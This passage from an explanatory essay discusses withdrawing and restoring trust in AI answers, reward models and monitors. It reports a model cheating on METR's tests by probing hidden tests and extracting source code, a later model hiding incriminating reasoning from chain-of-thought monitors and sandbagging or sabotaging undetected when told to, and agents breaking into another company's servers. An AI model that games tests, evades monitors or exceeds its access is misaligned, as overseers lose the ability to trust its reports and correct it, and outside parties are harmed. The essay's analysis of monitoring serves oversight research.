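When deciding what to recheck, the team should count only harm that a correction can still prevent. Rechecking the last two isn't worth the time yet, but the team should mark them as unverified so that nobody builds on the long proof by mistake. The recheck must not use the failed reward model or another model trained on its scores.

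Withdrawing trust from past answers depends on records made when they were accepted. For each answer, a team needs the versions of the policy and the reward model, the score and threshold, the number of candidates, any independent check, and the decisions that relied on the answer. A decision that also relied on a Lean proof can usually stand. If nobody recorded what a decision relied on, the team has to treat it as suspect. OpenAI recommends storing transcripts of agents' activity so that nobody can edit them later, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

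### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheating problem

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reported an evaluation in which it could not trust its own measurement. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same setup. In some tasks it hid code in intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

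| Cheating attempts counted as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR said that none of these figures was a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and other benchmark results to judge that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. That was a reasonable response to a failed measurement, but the replacement evidence was less independent because the benchmark results came from OpenAI.

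OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. In November OpenAI gave METR and three other organisations deeper access, including to training data and monitoring systems. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues the arrangement falls short of OpenAI's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

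METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to hide it.

### GPT-6 Astra's less revealing reasoning

That worry became relevant in September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. It also reports that Astra is less monitorable, meaning that monitors are less able to detect misbehaviour from its reasoning and actions. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there.

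The number of flags alone can't show which change caused the drop. Suppose Sol misbehaved in 2% of tasks and monitors caught 80% of these cases, so they flagged 1.6% of tasks. If they flagged only 0.8% of Astra's tasks, it could have misbehaved half as often, or it could have misbehaved just as often while the monitors caught only 40% of cases. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need cases in which they already know the model misbehaved.

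OpenAI ran tests of this kind by instructing Astra to evade its monitors. The model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI points out that a model told to evade monitors is different from one that decides to, and that its other evaluations found Astra better aligned than Sol. Both points are fair, but if a model can keep its reasons out of its chain of thought, a clean chain of thought is still weaker evidence about why it acted.

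OpenAI still monitors chains of thought, but it describes alignment (training the model to behave as intended) as the primary layer of protection and monitoring as an additional one. This is a partial withdrawal of trust. An alarm from the monitor is still evidence of a problem, but the lack of one shouldn't be the main reason to let a model act.

Chains of thought will probably become harder to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) found that better base models and some changes in architecture improved models' ability to reason without a chain of thought. It also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase their control over what they write in one. These abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but OpenAI concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor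 through their chains of thought. Evidence about one generation's reasoning therefore shouldn't be applied to the next without a new test. OpenAI has released many of its monitorability tests so that other developers can run them.

If training penalises a policy when its chain of thought contains a plan to cheat, the policy can learn to hide the plan. Training against a probe can have the same effect. OpenAI's September training guidelines therefore recommend that automated graders not see the chain of thought, according to The Indian Express. METR also credits OpenAI with not training against the chain of thought.

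This creates a conflict with process reward models. Rewarding each step of a chain of thought may improve reasoning, but it also teaches the policy to write whatever steps score well, so the text becomes weaker evidence of what produced the answer. Developers could reduce the conflict by scoring only the finished solution that the policy writes afterwards. Readers could then judge the solution as an argument, and monitors could still look for warning signs in the unscored reasoning.

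### The cost of withdrawing too readily

Suppose a system accepts 1,000 answers a week and 5% of them are wrong. Discarding every answer would throw away 950 right ones. If an expert takes half an hour to read each answer, reading them all takes 500 hours, or full-time work for about 12 people. They would find at most 50 errors, so each error found would take at least ten hours of reading. This is worthwhile only if an average error takes more than ten hours to put right.

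False alarms add reading time. If each alarm leads to one week of reading everything, a weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would waste about 1,300 hours a year. The sequential rule, with quarterly resets and an alarm at 80, would waste at most about 25 hours on average. People may also start to ignore a test whose alarms are usually false.

The right default depends on how quickly harm can happen and whether anyone can undo it. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI introduced a rule for training and evaluations in which its most capable models use tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious security alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covers. That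 much extra computation is reasonable when an agent might be attacking another company's servers, but it would make little sense for homework answers.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers must document safety before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, so trust would expire unless someone renewed it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, acknowledges that the company's stricter requirements slow its releases and cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company has held back.

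Withdrawing trust only for the tasks a model fails at lets developers keep using it for others. A reward model that fails in training may still be good at choosing which steps an expert should reread, and a judge that misses errors in geometry may be reliable in algebra. Developers can also raise the threshold or audit more answers before giving up on a score.

A source should also be able to regain trust. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model for long tasks after it failed in ways that existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI turned those failures into new tests, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. It reports that doing better on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use. Tests built from known failures can show that a repair worked, but not how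 often the model fails in other ways. To measure that, the developer needs another random sample, drawn after the repair.
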